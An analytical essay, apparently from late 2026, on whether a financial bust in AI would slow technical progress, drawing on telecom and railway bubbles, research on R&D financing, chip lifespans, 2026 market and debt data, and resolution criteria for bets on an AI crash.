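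There was far more fiber capacity than traffic. At the end of 2002, American backbones carried 100,000 terabytes a month, an average of about 300 gigabits per second. A single fiber carrying 80 wavelengths of light, each at 10 gigabits per second, could handle 800, so in principle one fiber had room for all of that traffic. Real networks need far more capacity because traffic runs between many places and peaks at certain hours, but telecom companies could plainly stop laying long-distance cable for years without delaying anyone. Broadband also reached most homes over existing lines, which cable and telephone companies could upgrade.

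### British railways in the 1840s

British railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845 and had lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Over the same five years, the length of line open in Great Britain rose from about 2,400 miles to about 6,000. Most of the lines that resulted from the mania therefore opened after share prices had begun to fall.

Spending on railway construction peaked around 1847, two years after share prices, because shareholders were legally bound to keep paying. Investors had usually paid only a deposit on their shares, and the companies could demand the rest as construction went on, however little the shares were then worth. Parliament authorized about 4,500 miles of new railway in 1846 alone, but promoters never built about a third of the authorized miles. An AI company has signed contracts and half-finished buildings to keep it going after a crash, but it can't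 demand more money from its shareholders.

### How often technologies outlive their bubbles

Two famous examples are too few to establish a rule, so optimists also cite *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018), which found that 37 of 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 led to bubbles. The paper looked for a rapid rise followed by a fall in the share prices of the companies behind each innovation. Bubbles tended to be larger for more radical innovations and for those that attracted more public attention. The companies typically sold new shares during the bubble, and their shares beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end. Wealth Professional's *Study of 175 years of data reveals insights* adds that the new capital was associated with faster growth in awareness of the innovation, even after the bubble burst.

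The study shows that important technologies often have bubbles. It can't show that technologies with bubbles usually turn out to be important, which is the claim people usually want to support when they cite it in discussions of AI. Its sample of 51 includes only major innovations, so it leaves out any technology that had a bubble and then disappeared. If there were 100 such failures in addition to the 37 major innovations that had bubbles, only 27% of the bubbles would have involved a major innovation. Good returns for shareholders and wider public awareness are also weak evidence that the technology itself kept improving.

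*Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) describes two larger collections of cases. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch studied 58 technologies over 150 years, only some of which produced speculative bubbles. Older research covered 46 new products, from cars and lasers to penicillin. Companies repeatedly rushed into a new market and most of them later left it, even before a venture capital industry existed. One explanation is that nobody knows at first what customers want, so companies try many designs, and those that chose losing designs close. A wave of bankruptcies among AI start-ups would therefore be weak evidence that the technology had failed.

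### What happens to research budgets

Traffic and track measure use. Economists have studied research budgets and patents to see whether invention also survives a bust, and their results are less comforting.

Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing innovation and growth*, examined spending on research and development (R&D) at American high-tech companies. Martinsson (2009), in *Equity Financing and Innovation*, who repeated the study for Europe, describes how it worked. The data covered listed companies in seven industries, including drugs, computers and software, from 1990 to 2004. A company counted as young for its first 15 years in the stock market data. In simplified form, the model was

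R this year = a × (R last year) − b × (R last year)² + c × cash flow + d × share sales + other terms

where R is R&D spending and every amount is a fraction of the company's assets. Last year's R&D stands in for the company's plans. If a company can always raise money for a promising project, extra cash or a successful share sale shouldn't lead it to do more research, so neither c nor d should be clearly positive. Brown and colleagues found significant effects of both kinds of money at young companies but not at mature ones. The effects were large enough for changes in the supply of finance to explain most of the boom in American R&D in the 1990s.

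A research boom that depends on share sales should end when those sales do. Brown and Petersen (2007), in *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector*, used the Nasdaq bubble to test this. R&D at companies that had gone public since 1970 rose and fell with their share sales, while R&D at older companies changed little. In 2000, the newer companies in the six industries studied did about 24% of all R&D by listed American companies, enough to matter to the wider economy.

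Martinsson found that R&D also depended on share sales among newly listed British companies, whose yearly share sales fell from 103% of their assets at the peak to 41% in 2001. In continental Europe, share sales fell even further, from 70% of assets to 9%, but he found no significant link between them and R&D. So a crash can cut research sharply in one country and much less in another, depending on how companies usually pay for it.

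These studies imply that AI research would be safer at the hyperscalers than at laboratories that depend on investors' money. The studies measure R&D spending, so they can't show how much invention the lost R&D would have produced.

### Which ideas get a trial

Investors also take larger gambles on start-ups when money is plentiful. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004, and ranked each quarter by how many start-ups got their first money. Start-ups first funded in a quarter at the 75th percentile had a 35% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20% for those at the 25th percentile. But among those that eventually went public, the ones from the busier quarter were worth about $54 million more, and start-ups from busy periods also had more patents and more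 citations to them.

An exciting new technology could both attract money and be risky, which would produce the same pattern even if the money itself changed nothing. To isolate the effect of money, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and university endowments often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so a good period for buyout funds also brings venture funds extra money, for reasons that have little to do with new inventions. The effects became larger when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used buyout fundraising from five to eight quarters earlier to predict venture activity, which suggests that money does change what investors try.

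The loss after a bust would then consist largely of risky companies that never get started. This loss is hard to see because nobody records those companies. Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, near the height of the boom, when Yahoo and AltaVista already dominated search. The stake was worth $4 billion by 2005. At least one investor more cautious than Sequoia turned Google down, which may have been a reasonable decision.

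*How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) matched venture funding to 2.68 million patents that American companies received between 1976 and 2017. In recessions, the number of early-stage deals fell by about 30%, while late-stage deals showed no clear change. Venture-funded start-ups' share of the patents fell from its normal 3.6% to about 3.4%, a relative drop of 5.6%.

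Patent quality fell more noticeably in recessions, when a patent from an early-stage start-up had about a 2% chance of being among the 1% most cited, compared with about 3% normally. This was mostly because investors chose safer companies, and they also put more of their money into companies they already owned. Individual companies didn't become less inventive. The damage can also spread to unrelated fields. Howell and colleagues cite research showing that, after the dot-com crash, investors with heavy losses in information technology were more likely to stop funding biotechnology companies.

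The leading AI laboratories are late-stage companies, so on this evidence a bust would harm their potential replacements more than the laboratories themselves. Start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession showed no such decline. According to Huxiu, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on November 19, 2026. That should give it similar protection, though its compute costs far more than anything these start-ups had to pay for. However, most of the recessions in the study were not technology busts, and a bust centered on AI could hurt large AI companies more than an ordinary recession does.

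### When the losses involve debt

The kind of crisis matters too. Bryan Hardy and Can Sever, whose research ITIF (2020) summarizes, found that in the four years after a banking crisis, patenting fell by 9.3% more in industries that rely heavily on outside finance than in other industries. They found no such difference after other kinds of crisis.

Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Research and/or Development*, studied companies that happened to have a lot of long-term debt coming due in 2008, just as lenders stopped lending. A one-standard-deviation increase in this debt burden led a company to cut its American R&D by 8%. Almost all of the cut fell on research rather than product development. The companies' patents became fewer or less cited over the next three to five years. An AI lab with debts to repay would face the same temptation to keep serving customers and finish the next release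 while cancelling experiments whose value might take years to appear.

Some evidence suggests that a bust can leave important inventions largely unharmed. *Crisis Innovation* finds that during the Great Depression, independent inventors in distressed areas filed far fewer patents, but the total number of later citations to their patents didn't noticeably fall. The lost patents may have been mostly unimportant. This finding may not apply to AI, however, because today's researchers need chips, which cost far more than a 1930s inventor's workshop.

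The economist Randall Morck suggests that manias may be good for an economy even though investors lose money, because companies otherwise spend too little on innovation. If he is right, a bust returns research to its usual level, which is too low.

### Crypto and the branches of AI

Cryptocurrency is the standard example of a technology whose use fell when investment did. Bitcoin lost about three-quarters of its value between November 2021 and November 2022. Trading in NFTs, digital certificates of ownership mainly for pictures, fell by more than 90% during 2022. Technical work continued through the slump. In September 2022, the developers of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, changed how it confirms transactions, which cut its electricity use by more than 99%.

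Use fell because so much of it was speculative buying. Email was just as useful after the Nasdaq crashed. AI is closer to email, since most customers use it to write, program or find things out. But if a laboratory ran out of investors and had to raise its prices, customers who had been paying less than the service costs to provide might use it less.

The branches of AI provide a closer comparison. The best count is a study of 914 companies that Huxiu republished from 动察Beating. The study's database draws on industry rankings, stock exchange listings, lists of defunct companies and research reports. Funding for computer vision, software that interprets images, peaked in 2020 and fell by 67% over the next two years. SenseTime, the leading Chinese company in the field, lost 83% of its market value from its highest closing price. Funding for healthcare AI fell by 75% after 2021. Funding for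 companies that automate office work fell by 86%, from $5.1 billion in 2021 to less than $700 million a year.

These busts were real for the people who worked in those companies, but they are weaker evidence about the technology, because the database records funding, not how well the software works. Computers kept getting better at interpreting images, partly because developers trained large general-purpose models on pictures as well as text. Some people also moved to developing large models, including the 22% of founders of Chinese large language model companies who came from companies in the previous wave of AI, most often computer vision companies.

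Staff are often what remains of a failed AI company. Symbolics, which made Lisp machines, went bankrupt in 1993, and its assets sold for about $535,000 in 1995. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion for a license to Character.ai's technology and rehired its founder, Noam Shazeer. Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, when Disney offered $20 million for it. But staff can move only if someone can pay for them. Computer vision researchers could move because other branches of AI were hiring, and a bust across the whole field would leave researchers fewer places to go.

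### Fiber lasts longer than chips

The internet and the railways also benefited because the infrastructure investors had financed lasted a long time. Fiber-optic cable lasts for decades, and trains still run on many routes from the 1840s. Buyers of a bankrupt telecom company's cable could also increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at its ends.

AI chips have a much shorter useful life. The large cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years. A chip may still work after that, but it can't be made faster. If performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the same money buys about seven times as much compute after five years. The old chip also uses space, electricity and cooling that its owner could use for a new one.

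Suppose every chip is retired exactly six years after purchase, and purchases of compute have been growing 2.5-fold a year but then stop completely.

| Years after purchases stop | Compute still in use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 6 | 0% |

Little of the stock disappears at first, because most of it is new. Then nearly all of it disappears within three years. Fiber that lasts 25 years would barely have begun to wear out by then.

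Owners retire chips mainly because better ones arrive, so if few new chips were coming, they would keep the old ones running for as long as the chips earned more than their electricity and upkeep cost. The buildings, cooling systems and grid connections last much longer than the chips, and a later generation of companies could fill them with new hardware. Trained models don't wear out. Still, the large stock of compute left by an AI bust would last a few years, whereas the capacity left by the telecom bust lasted a generation.

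### Spreading a technology and advancing it

The larger difference is in what people needed after the crash. The internet could reach another 250 million users by 2002 without anyone inventing a better fiber. Telecom companies connected more homes to a network whose long-distance links were nearly empty. Entrepreneurs could then build new services cheaply, and a service such as Google needed far less money to get started than the network had cost.

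AI could spread in the same way. People could keep finding uses for existing models, and a glut of chips would make those models cheaper to run. Different companies and countries might lead the spread. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) expects struggling American companies to charge more and turn toward military customers, while cheaper Chinese models with freely available weights (the internal numbers that make them work) win users elsewhere. The article's premise that language models were plateauing has not held up, but its forecast doesn't depend on it. Models that anyone can download would remain available even if their makers closed.

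Excess capacity from the last boom was enough for the internet's next decade of growth. To advance the best AI systems, however, the leading laboratories would soon need more compute than a bust had left behind, because better models have so far required more each time. One of the largest training runs now costs about 80 times what Sequoia paid for its whole stake in Google.

The telecom industry had a mild version of this problem. By 2001, equipment makers were close to selling systems that sent 40 gigabits per second on each wavelength of light, four times the usual rate. Telecom companies with idle fiber had little reason to buy them, even as internet traffic grew fourfold in two years. The systems came into wide use only later in the decade.

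## How far falling share prices have reached AI spending and research

A fall in share prices can slow AI only in stages. Companies first find it harder or more expensive to raise money. They then cut capital expenditure, the installed stock of chips grows more slowly, researchers have less compute, and new models improve less. Each step may fail to follow from the one before. In 2022 a market fall barely affected spending. By early December 2026, a new fall had made lenders cautious and hurt the weaker builders of data centers, but total spending on AI was still rising.

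### The fall of 2022

Shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost half their value during 2022. At their low in October, they were about two-thirds below their November 2021 peak. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and the AI boom began a few weeks after the October low, when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30.

The fall had little to do with AI. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March to more than 4% in December, which made distant profits less valuable to investors. Nvidia's sales of chips for video games also shrank by about a quarter in its financial year to January 2023, while its data center sales grew 41%, to about $15 billion.

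Meta's falling share price eventually affected its spending. The shares fell 64% in 2022 while capital expenditure rose from about $19 billion to $32 billion, and shareholders objected. Meta dismissed 11,000 people that November and cut capital expenditure by about an eighth in 2023, to about $28 billion. It still released two generations of its Llama models that year.

AI research was cheap in 2022 by today's standards, which limits the comparison. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to Sam Altman, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, could afford that from ordinary profits without borrowing.

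### The fall of autumn 2026

Share prices fell repeatedly in late 2026. On October 30 the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.9%, and the companies in the narrower Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). On November 5 the Composite fell another 5.5%, in a sell-off covered in the Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The index recovered, then lost 10% in the week ending November 20. On December 4 it closed at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

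That was about 12% below the October record, compared with falls of 33% in 2022 and 78% after the dot-com boom. Companies that depend on debt did much worse than the index. Oracle's shares reached their lowest price in more than three years on December 4. CoreWeave had lost almost a quarter of its value in one week in October, as Michael Parekh noted in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026).

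Most of the causes had nothing to do with how well AI works. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) begins with the Federal Reserve, which raised interest rates in September for the first time in over three years, making borrowing for data centers more expensive. In November, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress after promising tougher regulation and slower construction.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO on November 12 over a personal scandal that raised national security concerns. The board rejected his offer to return, then reversed itself on November 23 after the White House intervened, according to *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid that stumbled* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump pressed board* (Inquisitr, 2026) reported that Nvidia's shares rose 33% at the opening bell that day. The rise did not reflect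 any improvement in Nvidia's chips since the previous Friday. Several congressional investigations continue, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026).

Investors had hoped that Anthropic's initial public offering would lift the market. The shares gained 17% on their first day, November 19, but fell more than 8% the next. Colliander (2026) reports in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* that staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) estimate American companies will raise about $212 billion through initial public offerings in 2026, up from about $44 billion in 2025, and that such waves have often coincided with market peaks.

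One cause of the fall in share prices did concern the product. OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue (monthly revenue times twelve) of about $50 billion. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, after a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2, Xinhua reported. Flat sales are a more serious warning to investors than a scandal at a supplier, but sales measure what customers will pay for, which can differ from what the model can do.

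Investors can also lose money while being right about the technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had predicted very fast progress in AI, founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness. Colliander reports that the fund nearly collapsed in July 2026, when bets on AI made with borrowed money went wrong and its assets fell from about $45 billion to $10 billion.

### Borrowing becomes harder

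Lower share prices matter more now than in 2022 because the industry has started to rely on lenders. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees expected in *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026) that companies would have to turn from their own cash to debt because the planned investments were so large. By July, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had doubled their debt to $350 billion, according to *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe* (Dina, 2026).

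Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. It turned negative this year at most hyperscalers, according to ECB findings that Colliander summarizes, and they have sold more than $200 billion of bonds in the American market alone. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that among Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI), only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter.

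Official debt figures leave out large commitments. A hyperscaler may sign a long contract to use a data center that another company will build, and the builder then borrows against the promised payments. Under American accounting rules, the hyperscaler doesn't record the lease as a liability until the building is in use. The ECB estimates that Anthropic and seven large technology firms had more than $4 trillion of commitments outside their balance sheets in mid-2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion for seven companies, using a different method.

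A hyperscaler that has promised 15 years of rent under these contracts can't easily stop paying in a bust, which keeps data centers open and chips running. But if revenue disappoints, the rent uses up money that the company could have spent on newer chips.

Lenders have already pulled back. Companies around the world issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September, a fall of 80%, according to *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026). Bond sales vary widely from month to month, so the September figure alone could mislead. But banks were also tightening credit, and about $18 billion of loans for one Oracle data center campus were in trouble.

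The pressure varies widely between companies. Investors demanded a return of more than 15% a year to hold one of CoreWeave's bonds, and market prices implied a more than 60% chance that the company would miss payments, according to a New York Times report that Parekh cites. CoreWeave leases data centers for 15 years or more but rents them out for shorter periods, so it would still owe rent if its customers left. The hyperscalers can still borrow, though they also pay more to do so than other companies with the same credit ratings.

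### Lower forecasts, slower growth and actual cuts

A reported "cut" in AI spending can mean that analysts have lowered a forecast, that spending is growing more slowly, or that spending has actually fallen, as it must in an investment bust.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Those plans total up to $740 billion, and SpaceX would add up to $88 billion.

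On October 14, the research firm TrendForce estimated that capital expenditure by nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, would more than double to $957 billion in 2026 and exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027, as EconoTimes reported in *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). TrendForce had raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, still slower than the growth it expected in 2026.

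Some of the extra money pays for higher prices. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise from about $479 billion to nearly $920 billion in 2027, but it expects shipments to rise by only about 36%. Revenue per server would therefore rise by roughly 40%, partly because newer systems are more powerful and partly because memory and other parts are scarce. A 60% rise in spending may buy much less extra compute than it would at steady prices.

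The largest downgrade is for neoclouds, which Bloomberg Intelligence now expects to spend $754.8 billion from 2027 to 2030, about 40% less than its earlier forecast of $1.27 trillion (CFi.CN, *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修*, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence attributes the cut to tighter financing, infrastructure limits and worries about data center expansion. It also lowered its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%.

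Even after the 40% cut, the new neocloud forecast is still for growth. Bloomberg Intelligence expects spending to rise by about 40% in 2027 and by a high single-digit percentage in 2028. If growth then stayed at 8% a year, the four-year total would imply spending of about $120 billion in 2026, $168 billion in 2027 and $211 billion in 2030, about three-quarters more than in 2026.

| Payer | Capital expenditure in 2026 | Latest forecast | What has changed |
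|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Up to $740 billion | Bloomberg Intelligence lowered Microsoft by 11% and Amazon by 2% | Forecasts |
| Nine cloud companies, including four Chinese ones | $957 billion, up 106% | More than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60% | Growth would slow |
| Neoclouds | About $120 billion, if growth is 8% a year after 2027 | $754.8 billion for 2027 to 2030, instead of $1.27 trillion | Forecast lowered, growth would slow |

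A lower forecast for total spending can also hide a fall in annual spending. On November 11 the investor Stephanie Link suggested that companies might spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion on data centers by 2030 instead of $7 trillion, as Thoelcke reported in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (2026). If $1.5 trillion of that were spent in 2027, only $1.5 trillion to $2.5 trillion would remain for 2028 through 2030, or $500 billion to $830 billion a year. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different companies and kinds of spending, but Link's suggestion looks much more like a bust than Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast does.

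Parekh cites a count by the data firm RegLayer of at least 47 large American data center projects that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. Analysts at Bernstein thought only about 35% of planned American projects were credible. However, developers had not yet started spending on many of these projects, and local opposition or the lack of a grid connection stopped some that investors might have been willing to finance.

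Nvidia's sales show more directly what companies are buying. Nvidia reported on November 17 that quarterly revenue had doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers, and that net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct* (2026). But the quarter ended in October, before the worst of the market fall. Chipmakers also finance some of their customers, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes underlying demand hard to judge. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on December 4 after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its full quarterly accounts.

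### The chips already in service

In the autumn of 2026, owners had little reason to switch off their chips. Thoelcke cites Oracle's statement that its AI chips were in use 97.9% of the time and that it had renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher. CoreWeave's chief executive said the company was largely sold out through 2027. Prices for two of its older generations of Nvidia chips had risen 30% to 50% in a quarter.

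The rise in prices for old chips is surprising, given how quickly newer ones improve. It suggests that customers can't buy as many new chips as they want, so owners of four-year-old chips can still charge high prices. Prices would probably fall in a bust, but from a level at which running the chips is profitable.

All of these figures come from companies that want investors to believe demand is strong. Some of that demand comes from laboratories that depend on investors for money. If a laboratory ran out of money, it would stop renting, and a sold-out data center could quickly have room.

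Big losses for owners need not reduce the stock of computing hardware either. The research firm Gartner thinks $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be at risk of write-downs, according to Dina (2026) in *AI infrastructure spending*. A write-down lowers an asset's value in a company's accounts, but a written-down chip can still do the same work. Gartner also expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating as independent companies by 2030, Mills reports, but their data centers could keep running under new owners.

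### Who could go on paying

The hyperscalers could finance most of their present spending without borrowing. Arete Research expects capital expenditure to take nearly all of their operating cash flow in 2026 (Saxena, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, 2026). Another projection puts the cash shortfall of five American cloud companies at $93.4 billion (EconoTimes, *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap*, 2026), about an eighth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone plan to spend. If lenders refused all new loans and nothing else changed, the five companies could cover the gap by cutting spending by about the same amount.

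The industry as a whole is more exposed, since Mills says a third of AI capital expenditure comes from debt. Losing all of that funding would be severe, though still smaller than the halving of investment that Grunewald used to define a winter. In the earlier worked example, if spending fell by a third, the stock of compute would grow by 56% the following year instead of 150%.

Both calculations assume that companies would keep spending all their cash, but shareholders may not allow it. Meta cut its spending in 2023 although it could have afforded more. Executives at several hyperscalers might decide at the same time that their data centers were no longer worth the money.

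Some lenders may also be steadier than banks. Slok (2026) argues that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds finance much more of this boom than of earlier ones. Their obligations are long-term, so they don't face a sudden rush of depositors withdrawing money. For example, a pension fund that will pay pensions for 20 years is well suited to financing a data center with a useful life of 20 years.

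That is true of the building, but the ECB points out that much of the debt will outlast the chips inside. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* adds that the separate companies set up to own data centers may struggle to refinance loans that come due, and that private lenders may withdraw in bad times. A patient lender protects a project it has already financed but may well refuse to finance the next one, which would have added to the stock.

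Customers already pay a great deal for AI. Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly 50% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, when its free cash flow turned positive, according to Mills. But Gartner expects AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and to earn no more than $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Even if providers had no other costs, that revenue would cover only about half of that spending. Some customers are also switching to cheaper models that anyone can download.

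Governments could rescue part of the industry, but probably not the whole boom. Replacing half of the $828 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX may spend this year would cost $414 billion, about two-fifths of the American defense budget. The ECB says that debt is high in many advanced economies and that governments are overdue in repairing their finances. Supporting one or two laboratories would be much cheaper for a government worried about national security.

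Chinese companies depend less on American lenders, so they could continue through an American bust. But they also spend less. TrendForce's total, minus the $740 billion planned by the four big American companies, leaves about $217 billion for Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu together, so the Chinese share of the total is probably less than a quarter. The four Chinese companies could keep research going, but they couldn't buy all the chips that American companies stopped ordering.

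### How much of the spending serves research

Research uses a fairly small part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development, including training, and the rest on serving users. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If both companies divided their compute as OpenAI did in 2024, their research used 11% to 14% of the world's total.

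The share may have fallen since, because both laboratories now serve far more paying users. Including Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would raise the share, but much of the boom's spending still goes on chips that run finished models or do other work for cloud customers. The industry could in principle lose a large part of its spending and still have enough chips to continue research at today's level. It would not have enough for the growth in compute that has driven much of the progress so far.

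A bust would not fully spare research, since a laboratory short of cash would be tempted to cut experiments first. The laboratories also depend on some of the weakest data center builders. SB Energy, majority-owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, has contracts for $430 billion of future revenue, mostly from OpenAI. It needs $174 billion of capital to fulfill them, has not finished any data centers, and has put its share offering on hold, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Parekh.

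Anthropic has a $45 billion deal with the neocloud Nscale, which in August had about 25,000 advanced chips online out of nearly 500,000 planned. Anthropic can leave the deal if a major project in West Virginia is late, which protects its money, but it would then have to find the compute elsewhere. If a tighter credit market delayed Nscale's projects, it could reduce a leading laboratory's compute within a year or two, even if the laboratory had plenty of cash.

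### Progress on chips bought earlier

AI systems made some remarkable advances while share prices were falling. On October 26, four days before the first big drop, Axiom Math (2026) announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that it had a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the computer-checked version in 24 days.

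In early November a research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. It found the proof on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

Benchmark scores rose as well. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many academic subjects. When researchers introduced the test in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. METR published its latest time horizons on November 20, the last day of the Nasdaq's worst week in more than six years.

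These results are evidence against the idea that investors sold because AI had stopped improving, but they offer almost no evidence about whether a spending cut would slow that improvement. New chips take a quarter or two to enter service, and laboratories then need months to train and test a model. The models released in November 2026 therefore relied mostly on chips that companies had bought by the middle of the year, when lenders were still supplying more than $100 billion a month. The agents that worked on the proofs also ran on chips already in place.

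Good results this autumn are consistent both with the view that a bust would cripple AI research and with the view that it would do no harm, because purchases hadn't fallen. Meta cut spending in the year after its shares collapsed. If companies follow the same pattern this time, the first lower budgets would appear in 2027, and models trained with less compute than planned might not appear until late 2027 or 2028.

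Even then, the cause of a slowdown could be hard to identify. Many of the projects now running late are waiting for electricity or permission to build, and the new Congress may add further restrictions. Either these delays or new restrictions could leave laboratories short of compute in 2028, even if share prices didn't fall.

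## How to forecast a market fall and a technical stall separately

If companies cut their budgets in 2027 and weaker models follow a year later, people will argue about what happened unless they agreed beforehand on what would count as a market fall and what would count as a technical stall. Forecasters do this with a resolution criterion, a written rule for deciding whether a forecast or bet came true. People have already written many such rules for an AI crash or an AI winter, but these often measure something other than what their writers intended.

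### A bet on revenue

In May 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who had forecast a crash, made a bet with Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster. Ellen would pay $5,000 if the AI market hadn't crashed by the end of 2026, and Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if it had. Ellen and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, defined a crash as at least two of these three events:

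- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data center revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the fourth quarter of 2026.

At these stakes, both sides break even if the chance of a crash is one in six (5,000 / 30,000). Ellen put it at about one in four and Abramovitch at about 4%, so Ellen expected to gain $2,500 on average and Abramovitch $3,800. Abramovitch thought he would lose only if something unusual happened, such as fraud or turmoil at one of the companies. Eleven days later, Ellen cut his estimate to one in eight, which turned his expected gain into an expected loss of $1,250. He found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving.

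A reader had already noticed that the terms of the bet didn't match Ellen's opinion. Ellen expected a crash by 2029, most plausibly among investors, and thought customers might mostly keep their subscriptions. In that case he would lose, because he could win only if revenue collapsed at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Ellen had wanted to measure investment, but she and Abramovitch found a problem with every measure they considered. Abramovitch wanted to avoid anything that interest rates, tariffs or the wider market could move, and he worried that one huge funding round at a company such as SpaceX or Stripe could dominate the venture capital totals. The size of a laboratory's next funding round would mean little if it had only wanted a small top-up. Ellen thought Anthropic's valuation might not fall even in a slump, because its executives would refuse to sell shares at a lower price until they had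 no choice, much as homeowners hold on to their houses in a downturn. Abramovitch suggested the share of AI companies among the start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a well-known training program for founders. Ellen replied that the program was probably already choosing its next group, and that it was so keen on AI that it would be among the last to change course.

They settled on revenue because the companies' figures were public and easy to check. The bet was decided long before its deadline. In early 2026 a reader of the LessWrong copy of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* pointed out that Ellen could no longer win. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion, about eight times the threshold. Even at its late-2025 pace, it would have earned $3.3 billion in the first two months of 2026, and Anthropic had passed its thresholds for both years too. Abramovitch agreed and asked to be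 paid.

Nvidia's data center revenue could have halved, which would be strong evidence of an investment bust, without counting as a crash under the bet's third threshold. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, 12.7 times the threshold of $8.5 billion, and half of that would still have been more than six times the threshold. The autumn's fall in share prices did not affect the bet.

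The wording was also ambiguous, because Nvidia calls that October quarter the third of its financial year 2027, and its own "fourth quarter of 2026" had ended in January. Revenue was so far above the threshold that the ambiguity didn't matter, but in a closer case it could have determined who owed $25,000.

### Share prices, headlines and motives

Most public forecasting questions about an AI crash concern share prices, press coverage of them, or both. Many are on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on user-written questions and the price of a bet serves as a rough probability.

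In April 2026 Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* stood at 39%. To resolve yes, it requires at least three major financial news outlets to describe a downturn as an AI crash or the bursting of an AI bubble. It also requires either that three leading AI companies' shares stay at least 30% below their peaks for three months, or that venture funding and valuations fall for two quarters in a row. One trader was nervous about betting on no, in case a few outlets declared the bubble over after something like the DeepSeek scare of January 2025, when a cheap Chinese model caused Nvidia's shares to fall about 17% in a day. The creator's reply specified how long a downturn must last but not how far venture funding must fall, so a 1% decline would be enough if the news coverage were dramatic.

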